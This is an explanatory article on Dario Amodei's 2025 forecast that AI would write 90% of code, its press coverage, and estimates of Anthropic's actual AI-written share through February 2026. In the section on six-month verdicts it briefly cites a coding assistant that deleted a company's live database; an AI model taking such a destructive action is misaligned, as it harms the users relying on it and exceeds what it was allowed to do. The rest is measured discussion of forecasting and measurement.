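# Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code, and Anthropic's February 2026 claim to have passed it

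## What did Amodei predict in March 2025?

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Within twelve, he said, it might be writing essentially all of it. People have argued since over whether he was right. Much of the disagreement arises because Amodei made the remark in passing, during an answer about jobs, and did not specify whose code he meant. The debate gained new material in February 2026, when Mike Krieger, who leads the company's Anthropic Labs group, put the share for most Anthropic products at effectively 100%.

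### Anthropic, Claude and the writing of code

Amodei had earlier been vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he says that he and a group of colleagues had become convinced that AI systems would keep improving as developers put more computation and data into them. By his account, they left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic because they did not think OpenAI's leadership was taking the consequences seriously enough. Anthropic's model, Claude, takes written instructions and produces text, including program code.

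Programmers at a software company usually share a set of files called a codebase. To change it, a programmer edits a private copy and submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. Colleagues review the changes, automatic tests run on them, and the programmer fixes any problems. After approval, the programmer merges the changes into the shared codebase. Ryan Greenblatt's October 2025 article for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, counts code as merged when it enters a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. Plenty of code is never merged. For example, a programmer may write a script to rename a few thousand files, run it once and delete it.

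Some AI tools only suggest how to finish a line of code that the programmer has started. A coding agent can also edit files, run the code, read the error messages and correct its own work. Anthropic released one such agent, Claude Code, on 24 February 2025, two weeks before Amodei spoke. Simon Willison (2025) recorded the release on his blog that day in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Anthropic's launch post, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, describes a limited research preview of a tool that can search and read a codebase, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub, a website where many programmers keep shared code. Anthropic reported that in early testing the tool had finished, in one pass, tasks that would normally take at least 45 minutes by hand, and that its staff already found it indispensable.

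The AI-written share of a body of code is the percentage written by a model rather than typed by a person. A person may still have requested that code, read it closely and asked for changes.

### The answer about jobs

Mike Froman, the Council's president, interviewed Amodei. While discussing the best case for AI, Amodei described systems as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners that could do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. He said they would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. Froman then asked whether he expected that people would simply be able to do many more things, or that everyone would be "sitting on their sofa collecting UBI" (universal basic income, paid by the state).

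Amodei answered that it would be a complicated mix of the two and would depend on policy. He said he had "a fair amount of concern" about jobs, but that comparative advantage was a powerful tool. Comparative advantage is the idea that people can gain by specialising in what they are relatively best at, even when someone else is better at everything. Amodei's example was programming, where he thought AI was progressing fastest.

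According to the Council's transcript, which is labeled "uncorrected", Amodei said "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He then said, more guardedly, that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

Three to six months after the talk is 10 June to 10 September 2025, so the deadline for the 90% forecast was 10 September. Twelve months after the talk is 10 March 2026.

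Amodei committed himself more firmly to the 90% claim than to the claim about all code. "I think we'll be there" is a forecast, and it was wrong if the deadline passed without AI writing 90% of code. "We may be" asserts only a possibility, so strictly speaking nothing that happened by 10 March 2026 could have refuted it, although a chief executive who raises such a possibility before a policy audience presumably takes it seriously. Fortune (2025), reporting on 13 March, quoted the "may" correctly in its text, but its photo caption had Amodei saying that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year. The article also dropped the "I think" from the 90% forecast. Redwood Research was still pointing out in October that Amodei had never said he expected essentially all code to be AI-written within twelve months.

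Amodei went on to say that even with AI writing 90% of the code, programmers would still have to specify the conditions of the work, decide what application to build and choose its overall design. They would also have to make new code fit with code others had written, and use common sense to judge whether a design was secure. He expected human productivity to rise as long as people had to supply these small pieces. This is an argument from comparative advantage, in which the AI writes most of the code and the programmer becomes more valuable for the parts the AI does badly.

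He did not think this would last. Eventually, he said without giving a date, "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", until AI could do everything people can, in every industry. He thought it better for this to happen to everyone than for AI to take a random half of all jobs, because in that case society would be telling half its members that they were useless.

So the forecast about code was a premise in a larger argument, where it illustrated a period in which programmers keep their jobs and get more done. Fortune's report opened by saying that the prediction could kill thousands of software development jobs. That is a fair worry given where Amodei thought things were eventually heading, but he did not tie job losses to the three-to-six-month window or the twelve-month date. What he said was consistent with AI writing 90% of code without any fall in the number of programmers.

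### How likely, and counted how?

Amodei gave no probability for the 90% forecast. A few minutes earlier, he said he had "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, but that referred to the broader trend toward systems of Nobel Prize-winning intelligence, not to the code forecast. Later in the evening, he said he could be wrong about the scale of what was coming, again referring to the whole outlook.

Amodei gave no probability, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to infer one from the range "three to six months". Amodei presumably put even odds on AI writing 90% of code by some point in that range, perhaps four and a half months, or late July 2025. Greenblatt estimated that this implied a chance of around 65% within six months. This reading is generous to Amodei, since a listener could just as well take an unqualified "we'll be there" to mean 80 or 90%, which would make a miss count more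 against him.

He was no more specific about how to calculate the percentage. The phrase "is writing" shows that he meant new code, not existing software. But one could count lines of merged code, every line anybody found useful (including throwaway scripts), or whole tasks. One could also weight code by its value.

Greenblatt thinks Amodei must have meant code for the kinds of job that Anthropic's staff sometimes do, or might have done if AI had not, most likely counted by what ends up in the company's repositories (where it stores its code). Counting every line would make little sense, since a ten-line program can print a million lines of code that nobody needs. Greenblatt's definition leaves out code a model generates during its own training, and probably scripts that no one merges. It includes code that no one would have bothered to write without AI, provided it is the sort of thing employees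 write. For example, if a team builds ten extra web pages for viewing experiment results because AI labour is cheap, all ten count towards the total and raise the AI-written share.

On balance, a count of lines, restricted to code that people actually keep, fits Amodei's words best. He said "90 percent of the code", and lines are the ordinary way to measure how much code there is. He also went straight on to list work that would remain with the programmer, nearly all of it deciding and judging, which suggests that he had separated writing code from the rest of the job before he put a percentage on it. Jessica Taylor, who grades forecasts every year, writes in *2025 in AI predictions* that the number of lines "is not a relevant metric" for this one. Her objection has some force because Froman had asked about employment, and a count of lines has little bearing on employment if the remaining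 tenth is the difficult part. The choice of unit matters less for the twelve-month remark, because once AI writes essentially all the lines, hardly any code is left for people to write, however it is weighted.

### All programming, or only Anthropic's?

The largest gap concerns whose code the claim covers. The first press reports presented it as covering everyone's. Fortune wrote of "90% of all the code produced". Business Insider wrote that AI might write all of the code "in our software" within a year, in a report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). Neither report suggested that Amodei might have been describing his own company.

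On 16 October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) listed the forecast among recent AI predictions that had failed, in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter called Rasool replied the next day that, according to Amodei, AI was now writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Bouchard answered that this was irrelevant because the prediction was about all code, and nothing in its wording limited it to Anthropic.

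On 19 October another commenter, niplav, posted the longer passage from the interview and defended the narrow reading, arguing that the words "we are finding" indicated that Amodei was reporting from inside the company. niplav added that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had disagreed when asked, saying the passage could be read as covering the entire world.

Bouchard had two replies. The better one was that if Amodei had said that what we are finding is that AI will soon be writing 90% of grant applications, nobody would conclude that he meant grant applications written at Anthropic. "We are finding" can simply mean "we are learning", which describes how the speaker knows something rather than what the claim is about. Bouchard's other reply drew on Amodei's later defence of the forecast. Amodei conceded that some people thought it wrong, then said that it was true "within Anthropic" and at a number of other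 companies. Bouchard asked why he would add the restriction if the claim had been restricted from the start. This is weaker evidence, because someone who had meant Anthropic all along might say much the same thing to critics who had taken him more broadly.

The forum exchange did not use the rest of the transcript, where Amodei's "we" refers to different groups. He plainly means Anthropic when he says "We released this thing called the Anthropic Economic Index", AI researchers in general when he worries that "I or we, the field" might be mistaken about a new training method, and everybody when he says that we will all have to rethink usefulness. The pronoun alone is therefore not enough to support the narrow reading. The Economic Index also summarises how people in different fields use Claude, so Anthropic had information about programmers outside the company, and Amodei could have been "finding"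 things about them. But the phrase "the world where" does not establish the broad reading either, since people also use such phrases about a single workplace, such as a paperless office.

The strongest evidence for the wide reading is the question Amodei was answering. Froman had asked what AI would do to employment. Amodei introduced his example as "coding, programming", spoke of "the programmer" in general, and ended by talking about every industry. A figure for one company's engineers would have been odd in that answer unless he offered it as an early sign of what was coming elsewhere, and he did not present it that way.

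The best argument for the narrow reading is that the wide one is implausible. For AI to write 90% of the world's code within six months, millions of programmers would have had to change how they worked almost at once, many of them at banks and government offices that are slow to approve new software. Amodei himself told the same audience that perhaps a few million people, concentrated in Silicon Valley, grasped how big the technology could be, while everyone else thought of it as chatbots. That remark is hard to reconcile with a forecast of near-universal adoption by September. But the argument isn't conclusive, because people do make rash forecasts.

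Redwood Research adopts the narrow reading and calls it charitable, but grants that the prediction could reasonably be about all professional software engineering, in which case it "looks substantially worse". The narrow reading is charitable only if AI writes a larger share of the code at Anthropic than at other companies. That is likely, since Anthropic's staff get new models first and have every reason to try their own product, though code for AI research may also be harder to hand over to AI than the routine business software many programmers write elsewhere. The wide reading is the stronger account of what Amodei's listeners heard, if "all code" is taken in Greenblatt's sense of professional software rather than every line anyone writes.

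## How was the prediction received up to its September 2025 deadline?

Business Insider, Fortune and Entrepreneur reported the forecast within four days of the talk. Over the following weeks, software executives and programmers argued about it, often in a cruder form than Amodei's own. The publications that returned to it around the September deadline called it a failure, though they had very little data on how much code AI was writing.

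### What the first reports changed

Business Insider kept Amodei's hedge about the twelve-month date, and other outlets, including the business magazine Entrepreneur, took his words from its report. In Entrepreneur's 14 March article, *I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern*, Shibu (2025) wrote that Amodei had said AI would write "every line of code within the next year". The hedge appears only in the next paragraph, which quotes him saying "we may be in a world" where that happens.

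Shibu's Entrepreneur article also joined two remarks that Amodei had made separately. It quotes his concern about jobs and follows it directly with the twelve-month forecast, as if the forecast were the reason for his concern. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, the forecast is in the hopeful half of his answer, which he opens with "On one hand". The article does go on to report Amodei's view that developers would keep their jobs for now.

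Fortune's headline on its article by Fore (2025) went further, presenting a prediction about code as a threat to jobs. According to the headline, executives at Anthropic, IBM and Meta were warning that AI "is coming for software developer jobs". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had given no such warning. Fore reports further down that Krishna disagreed with Amodei's forecast and was optimistic about programmers.

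### The argument among executives

Krishna spoke at the SXSW festival in Texas on 11 March, the day after Amodei's talk. He expected that "more like 20-30% of the code could get written by AI", but gave no date for that figure in the remarks Fore quoted. Google's chief executive had already reported a similar share, saying that AI wrote more than 25% of the company's new code.

Krishna's reason was that programming varies too much for AI's share to go very high. Slashdot's *IBM CEO Doesn't Think AI Will Replace Programmers Anytime Soon*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes him more fully. Krishna granted that some uses were really simple, but thought there was "an equally complicated number of ones where it's going to be zero". The wording is muddled, but if he meant that hard cases are about as common as easy ones, AI could write all the code in the easy half and still reach only about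 50% of the total. On jobs, he was close to Amodei's short-term view. He argued that a company whose staff can produce 30% more code will want more code written, because productive companies gain market share and can then offer more products.

According to Business Today's *90% of what programmers write* (2025), Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, posted that he "readily" agreed with the 90% figure because 90% of what programmers write is boilerplate, routine code that varies little from one program to the next. He borrowed a distinction from *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software engineering, between essential complexity, which is the difficulty of the problem itself, and accidental complexity, which is the extra work that programmers' tools and methods impose. Vembu thought AI was removing the accidental kind and leaving the essential kind to people.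 He did not know whether AI could find patterns that nobody had found before.

Krishna and Vembu both broadly divided programming into an easy part that AI can do and a hard part that it can't, but they disagreed about how large the easy part is. Neither offered data, and they may have been counting different things, since Krishna spoke of use cases and Vembu spoke of what programmers write. Both could be right, because a project can be hard as a whole and still consist mostly of routine lines. Vembu also set no deadline, so he only partly agreed with the forecast for September.

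The Indian broadcaster NDTV asked in its headline on the same post whether AI would "Steal Most Coding Jobs", and answered that Vembu "Says Yes" and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Agrees". Neither man's words amount to a prediction that most coding jobs will go. Vembu had written about a share of code and had added that programmers were still necessary. Altman said that each engineer would "do much, much more for a while" and that at some point "maybe we do need less software engineers". He also guessed that AI was already writing more than half the code at many companies.

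Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, a company whose product builds apps and websites with AI, went further than Vembu. NDTV's *Replit CEO Explains Why Learning To Code Is Pointless In AI Era* (2025) quotes him on a scenario in which, "like what Dario just said recently, all code will be AI-generated". In that case, he said, learning to code would be a waste of time, though he acknowledged that other people would make different assumptions. Masad was repeating the stronger version of the forecast, which left out Amodei's "may" and the tasks Amodei had said programmers would still do. In a later post, he was firmer and said the conclusion had been hard to reach after years of promoting coding.

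Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025) reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, would be surprised if the automation of coding took until 2027. This sounded bolder than Amodei's prediction, but Weil was answering a different question. Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* reports that the interviewer had cited Anthropic for the idea that functional code would be 99% automated by 2027.

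Weil's evidence came from programming contests. He said that an early version of OpenAI's o1 model had ranked about millionth in the world, that the finished o1 was in the top thousand, and that the forthcoming o3 was 175th. That is remarkable progress, but contest problems are short and specify exactly what a correct program must do. The rankings don't measure how much of a company's code a model writes, which also depends on whether programmers use it and whether it can cope with a large existing codebase.

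Mark Zuckerberg had been telling investors since January that AI would soon match a mid-level engineer, but even he was more cautious than Amodei about the share of code AI would write. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him in April predicting that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within the next year, a deadline about seven months after Amodei's.

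Altman, Weil and Masad, like Amodei, ran or helped to run companies that charge for AI coding tools. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was sound, although they also saw new models before almost anyone else.

### What programmers thought

Readers of Slashdot, a technology news site long popular with programmers, discussed Krishna's remarks on 12 March. Most who commented on the substance agreed more with Krishna than with Amodei. One called 20 to 30% within three to six months "bang on", and said that going from programming competitions to decent real-world work would take something close to human-level AI. Others thought that AI did well with widely documented tools but badly with a company's private code, or with unusual cases that nobody had written about online. A reader called Tablizer compared the situation to self-driving cars, which had seemed almost ready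 some 15 years earlier but then got stuck on rare situations.

Many of the objections would have applied even if the forecast came true, because they were about whether a 90% share would matter as much as it sounds or would do harm. Several readers said that writing new code takes up little of a software engineer's time compared with testing, debugging and working out what existing code does, though another replied that developers do spend most of their hours coding. Two others worried that if AI takes the simple jobs beginners learn on, companies will run short of people able to check its work.

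Some responses were favourable. A reader called Murdoch5, who usually dismissed AI as nearly useless, said a code-checking program had flagged an error in some five-year-old code the day before. The program's AI option explained the error and supplied a correct fix, which let Murdoch5 remove an old workaround. In response to fears of job losses, another reader said that programming languages and tools had made programmers vastly more productive over the decades, and that the number of programmers had grown.

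### The verdicts at six months

People began calling the prediction a failure before the deadline. In late August, a programmer's blog post, *Anthropic CEO predicted '90% of Code will be made by AI* (2025), said it hadn't happened "except if you live in other world". The title described the prediction as six months old, about two weeks before it was. The writer argued that 90% "across the board" had never been realistic for 2025, but warned readers against concluding that AI can't code, since it was "getting better fast".

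Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew of The Information, a technology news site, also assessed the prediction slightly early. They wrote in their column, *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, that the forecast had been made "over six months" earlier, but the column appeared within days of a 2 September court ruling on Google. They asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, how the prediction had held up. Its answer began with the grade F and called the forecast "wildly off the mark". The answer included an estimate, based on industry surveys, that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production, meaning the software that customers run.

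This was the only prominent verdict to estimate AI's share of code across all programming, but the estimate is shaky. It is a chatbot's summary of surveys, and Claude had no privileged view of the world's codebases, or of Anthropic's. If AI wrote 40% of all code but at most 25% of production code, a line from an AI was no more than half as likely to reach production as a line that a person typed. Programmers may have been discarding that much AI code, but it is just as possible that Claude had combined surveys of different people with different questions. Still, the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of more than two for the true share to be near the predicted 90%, and a few more days could not have made up the difference.

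Palazzolo and Drew also spoke to Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of Julius AI, which makes an AI tool for data analysis. He would not have been surprised if AI was writing 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see and click on. He put the share much lower for backend code, which runs the infrastructure behind it. His frontend guess was loose because it included code that AI had only "initially drafted in some way".

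The best-known verdict came from the technology site Futurism, whose article *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* called the prediction "Not even close" and reported a consensus that there was "essentially zero chance" that AI was writing 90% of code. Futurism didn't name anyone who held that view, and it admitted that the share was hard to quantify.

Futurism also misreported the prediction. It said that 90% in six months was Amodei's "worst-case scenario" and that he had thought AI could be writing essentially all code in three months. By that account, the larger claim had already failed in June. Amodei had actually given it twelve months, so in September its deadline was still six months away.

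None of Futurism's evidence measured how much code AI was writing. The article cited research in which AI slowed developers down, a finding that programmers who used AI created ten times as many security vulnerabilities, and a coding assistant that had deleted a company's live database. The slowdown could count indirectly against a high share, if programmers noticed it and gave up the tools. The security finding doesn't show how many programmers were using AI to write code, and the deleted database was a single accident. All three are reasons to doubt that AI was doing the work well, but AI could write 90% of code even if the code was bad.

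Ross Kelly was more careful in ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, published after the deadline. The headline had the prediction "nowhere nearly" coming true, but Kelly himself wrote that it "hasn't quite come to fruition". He acknowledged that measuring AI's share of code across industries would be extremely difficult, and relied on company statements and developer surveys. Google and Microsoft had put the share at around a quarter to a third, but Google's statement dated from November 2024 and Microsoft's from April 2025, too early to establish the share in September 2025. Much of the survey evidence was about whether developers trusted AI's code, which again concerns quality rather than share.

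All three publications took the prediction to be about the whole industry, and on that reading they were very probably right. Even Altman, who had reason to estimate high, had said in the spring that AI's share of code at many companies was only somewhere above half. Their evidence did not establish how much of the code inside Anthropic AI was writing.

By then, some programmers had reached 90% in their own work. In *Comment on Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, a reply to Futurism's article, MangoCats said AI had written 90% of the code they had produced in the past month. They also threw away more of it than of the code they used to write by hand, so the figure would probably be different if only merged code were counted. They added that writing code is typically less than half of what an engineer contributes, and that the rest includes establishing what customers need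 and agreeing on a design with colleagues.

At the end of the month, a more prominent developer, Armin Ronacher, reported that AI had written more than 90% of an infrastructure component at his new company. Ronacher created Flask, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Willison (2025), in *29th September 2025*, remarked that the 90% idea had until then come mostly from people selling AI tools, but that he was increasingly hearing it from "much more credible sources". Ronacher had been very sceptical before coming to his view. In the extract in Conffab's *90%* (2025), he still sees good reasons to doubt that AI will write all code, but describes his own situation as close to that.

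Ronacher's figure covers one component, and he is an expert who had to watch the AI closely. When he asked for a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send to a service, the AI's version ran but stored its data poorly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that stop many users from retrying at the same instant. Ronacher thought someone who knows rate limiters could easily fix this, but that it was dangerous for someone who doesn't. This arrangement, with the AI writing code and an expert supervising it, is much like the division of labour Amodei had described in March.

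## Was AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025?

AI was very probably not writing 90% of the merged code across Anthropic by the end of 2025. Some teams had reached 90% by October, and the company may have come close on a looser count that includes scripts people ran once and threw away. Anthropic released no measured figure in 2025, so the evidence is a handful of remarks by Amodei, an outside researcher's conversations with staff, and a staff survey about something slightly different.

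### Amodei's remarks in September and October

On 17 September 2025, a week after the 90% deadline, Amodei spoke at a Washington summit hosted by the news site Axios. Axios (2025) reported him saying that AI's ability to displace workers was accelerating, and that this was already happening at Anthropic, where Claude was writing the "vast majority" of the code for future versions of itself. The claim includes no number and covers only the code used to build Claude.

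Redwood Research quotes a more specific remark by Amodei from the same month, perhaps from the same event. He said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He added that he had said something like this three or six months earlier, and that "people thought it was falsified because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

At the low end of that range, 70%, people would still write three lines of code in ten, three times the share they would write at 90%, and the prediction would have missed even at Anthropic. Greenblatt guesses that Amodei had only a vague sense of the figure and expressed it in a "somewhat misleading/hype-y way", implying that the prediction had come true while conceding that it probably hadn't.

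Amodei's account of his critics is also inaccurate. Press assessments around the deadline were mostly about how much code AI was writing and how good it was. TIME, reporting from an Anthropic event in Washington that same week, said the prediction "was proven incorrect" and did not mention layoffs when discussing it. Some people had treated the forecast about code as a forecast about jobs, as Fortune did in March.

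Amodei went further at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, which opened in San Francisco on 14 October according to TechRadar's *Dreamforce 2025* (2025). In an on-stage interview with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, Amodei brought up the prediction himself. He said that some people thought it was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant that the model was now writing 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

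That answer is much weaker than the claim. A team can be at most ten points above 90%, but a team that writes much of its own code can be far below it. If one team is at 60%, it takes three equally productive teams at 100% to bring the average up to 90%. So if only "many" teams had reached 90%, the company as a whole was almost certainly short of it. Amodei was also describing mid-October, five weeks after the deadline, so even the unqualified claim would not have shown that Anthropic met it.

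Several news outlets reported the first statement but omitted the correction. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) reported on 19 October that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and several partner companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* had a similar headline, but its text attributed the 90% to "most teams". That is closer to Amodei's statement but still too strong, because he had said "many".

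### What Greenblatt found

Greenblatt investigated the claim for Redwood Research later that month. Besides Amodei's public remarks, he considered an Anthropic employee's statement at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. After talking privately with other Anthropic employees, he judged that statement to be "straightforwardly false".

He said AI wrote around 90% of the merged lines on a minority of teams, but "much less than 90%, more like 50%" across all of Anthropic. If one counts all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone ran once, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure.

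If he was right, much of Anthropic was far below 90%. Suppose the teams at 90% produced a third of the company's merged code. For the average to be 50%, AI would have written only about 30% of the rest. This is consistent with what Amodei told Benioff, because a third of the teams at a large company could still be "many".

Counting the throwaway scripts can greatly change AI's share of the code. Suppose AI wrote half the merged lines and every line of the scripts. Its combined share would be 70% if staff produced two lines of script for every three merged lines, and 90% if they produced four lines of script for every merged line. Few people count the scripts they delete, so the true ratio is unknown.

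"Closer to 90% than to 50%" means above 70%, which is where Amodei's September range begins. Greenblatt and Amodei may therefore have agreed about the facts, with Amodei counting everything Claude produced that somebody used. Greenblatt accepts that count as reasonable only if the speaker makes clear that he is using it, and Amodei did not. People don't usually count commands an engineer typed once and forgot as part of the code that engineer has written.

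An AI company also has to decide whether to count what models produce for training. Greenblatt excludes both the code a model writes during its own training and synthetic data, which is material a model generates for use in training. Training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, are harder to classify. He would count an environment that an AI developed if an Anthropic employee might plausibly have built it instead. He would probably not count environments that AI generates automatically, and he excludes work that only contractors would have done. He thinks the cleanest test is to leave out the teams that make synthetic data and training environments, and count only merged code everywhere else.

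### The uncorrected record

Greenblatt was more troubled by what Amodei did after the deadline than by the forecast itself. Amodei had in effect taken back "absolutely true" a moment after saying it, but he never clearly corrected it, and journalists "very reasonably" reported the first statement. Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei had incentives to suggest both that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. He advised against trusting Amodei's off-the-cuff statements much, even on a question as simple as how much of Anthropic's code AI writes.

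He conceded that a careful reader of the whole exchange could come away with nearly the right idea, and that people often misinterpret Amodei. But he saw a wider pattern in which Anthropic's leaders don't correct misconceptions that suit them, although some of the leaders know these are false. He argued that this matters more for Anthropic than for most companies because part of its plan for reducing catastrophic risks from AI depends on the public trusting what it says about how capable and dangerous its models are.

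Greenblatt wrote that if Anthropic considers the AI-written share of its code an important measure of its own automation, it should publish an official figure somewhere more credible than a conference stage and say exactly how it counted. He suggested a system card, the document in which an AI company describes a new model's abilities, tests and risks. He believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards because more safeguards there prevent false statements. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a section on how staff used the model, so a figure for code would have fit there.

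### How far to trust the 50% estimate

Outsiders can't check Greenblatt's own number, which is the same weakness he complained of in Amodei's. He doesn't say how many employees he spoke to, which teams they worked on or whether any had seen data. He presents the estimates as his "current understanding". He had also predicted that Amodei would be wrong, so he had some stake in the answer.

Still, the conclusion that Anthropic was below 90% is much more certain than the 50% estimate. Even if Greenblatt's estimate was 20 points too low, the true share would have been only 70%. Amodei's "not uniformly" also supports this conclusion, and he had every reason to claim as much as he could.

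Programmers who replied to Redwood Research's article reported very different experiences. A software developer with more than 20 years' experience, who had repeatedly got poor results from AI coding assistants, thought even 50% was far too high, unless most of it was padding. The developer described what looked like AI-generated code in which three quarters of the API endpoints (the addresses where other programs send requests) were never used, apparently because the AI had generated a full set of operations for every kind of record. Another programmer found 50% plausible and had probably reached it personally a few months earlier. This programmer agreed that comments, defensive error handling and above all tests inflate the line count, and had seen small changes in which such code was five times as long as the "real" code, but argued that it usually had some value, even if not much.

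A third commenter already had Claude Code writing more than 90% of their code, but described it as "a more heavily automated keyboard". Claude typed the lines under close supervision, and perhaps only 10% of the time did it do something interesting by itself that reached production without heavy rewriting. Another reader relayed a similar view from an Anthropic employee, who had said that 90% wasn't a crazy figure, but that "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%". This account is second-hand, and it's unclear whether the employee was describing the whole company or only calling the number believable.

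These reports come from people who chose to comment on a blog post, so they can't establish an average for Anthropic or anyone else. But they make it easier to believe Greenblatt's view that AI's share of the code was uneven across the company. If that share could range from almost nothing to over 90% among individual programmers in the same month, it could vary among teams too. One commenter imagined nine straightforward web apps written entirely by AI and one codebase of valuable algorithms written mostly by hand. In that case, AI's overall share could be 90% even though people had written most of the most important code.

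Another commenter expected Anthropic's share to be lower than other companies', because building AI is harder than most programming. For example, Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had recently said on a podcast that he used AI heavily for web apps but had written his new project, Nano Chat, with only autocomplete. One project is weak evidence, but it suggests that even with early access to Claude, Anthropic's researchers may not have used AI to write a larger share of their code than people building ordinary websites did.

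The most important objection in the comments was that "the denominator isn't fixed". When a tool makes some kind of code easier to write, people produce more of it. A programmer who used to write 1,000 lines a month could still write those by hand, have Claude add 9,000 lines of tests and charts, and reach 90% without handing over any of the old work. Greenblatt's definition deliberately includes merged code of this kind, so the objection doesn't count against his 50% figure, but it suggests that even 90% would have been less of an achievement than it sounds.

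### Anthropic's study of its own staff

On 2 December 2025, Anthropic published *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, the most detailed account that year of how its staff used Claude. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions from February and August.

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it. Respondents tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, dull or unimportant, and to keep high-level design for themselves. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would have seen the flaw.

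The 59% does not confirm Greenblatt's estimate of 50%, because respondents were estimating a share of their work, and much of an engineer's work produces no code. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, at 55% of respondents, while 42% used it daily to understand existing code and only 37% to implement new features. An engineer who asks Claude to explain a program and then fixes it by hand has used Claude for the whole job, although Claude has written none of the code. If another engineer spends four days a week on design and meetings and has Claude write everything on the fifth, Claude writes 100% of the code but is used in only 20% of the work.

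The delegation figure is no better a guide to who writes the code, because it depends on how much checking people do. If Claude wrote every line and an engineer reviewed each one, the engineer might well say that nothing had been fully delegated. Some respondents took "fully delegated" to mean work that needed no checking, while others took it to mean work that needed only a light check. The figure is also coarse, because 0 to 20% is the lowest of the five bands in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study.

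Two other findings look more promising because they come from records rather than memory. Anthropic reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This figure counts finished changes, whoever wrote them. If engineers had kept writing as many as before and Claude had written all the extra ones, Claude's share would have been 40%. But the share could be higher if Claude also took over many of the changes engineers used to write, or lower if it merely saved them time to write more themselves.

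The transcripts show Claude taking on harder jobs with less help. Between February and August, its longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the share of its tasks that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%. But the transcripts cover only work people did with Claude Code, so they don't show how much code people wrote without it.

The sample probably leaned towards people with strong feelings about Claude. About half the respondents answered a notice on internal message channels, and the rest were the 31% who replied out of 207 people the researchers contacted directly. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* puts Anthropic's workforce at 3,000, though many of them would not have been engineers or researchers. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated how much Claude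 helped them. Those biases would mostly push the figures up, which makes the low delegation figure more striking.

Anthropic published a careful study of its own use of AI about seven weeks after Amodei's Dreamforce appearance, but the study did not include the number Greenblatt had asked for. Anthropic had collected the data in August, before the 90% deadline, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

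There is no direct evidence for the last weeks of 2025. In October, Greenblatt thought Anthropic would probably reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026, so reaching it by the end of 2025 was just possible. That now looks unlikely. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code, and there is no obvious reason why the share would have been higher six months earlier.

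## What did Anthropic say in February 2026, and how was it presented?

On 3 February 2026 Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic Labs, said that Claude was writing effectively 100% of the code for most of Anthropic's products. Some news outlets reported this as proof that Amodei had been right, and others as Anthropic beating a target. Krieger's figure did not cover the whole company, for which an Anthropic spokesperson had given a figure of 70 to 90% a few days earlier.

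### The January statements

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its team, had been saying since December that AI wrote 100% of his own code. Willison (2025) reproduced a post in which Cherny said he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days, and that Claude Code, running the Opus 4.5 model, had written every line. The pull requests added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. That is nearly nine pull requests a day, each adding about 150 lines on average. A count of lines written would include all 40,000, although the software grew by only about 2,000 lines.

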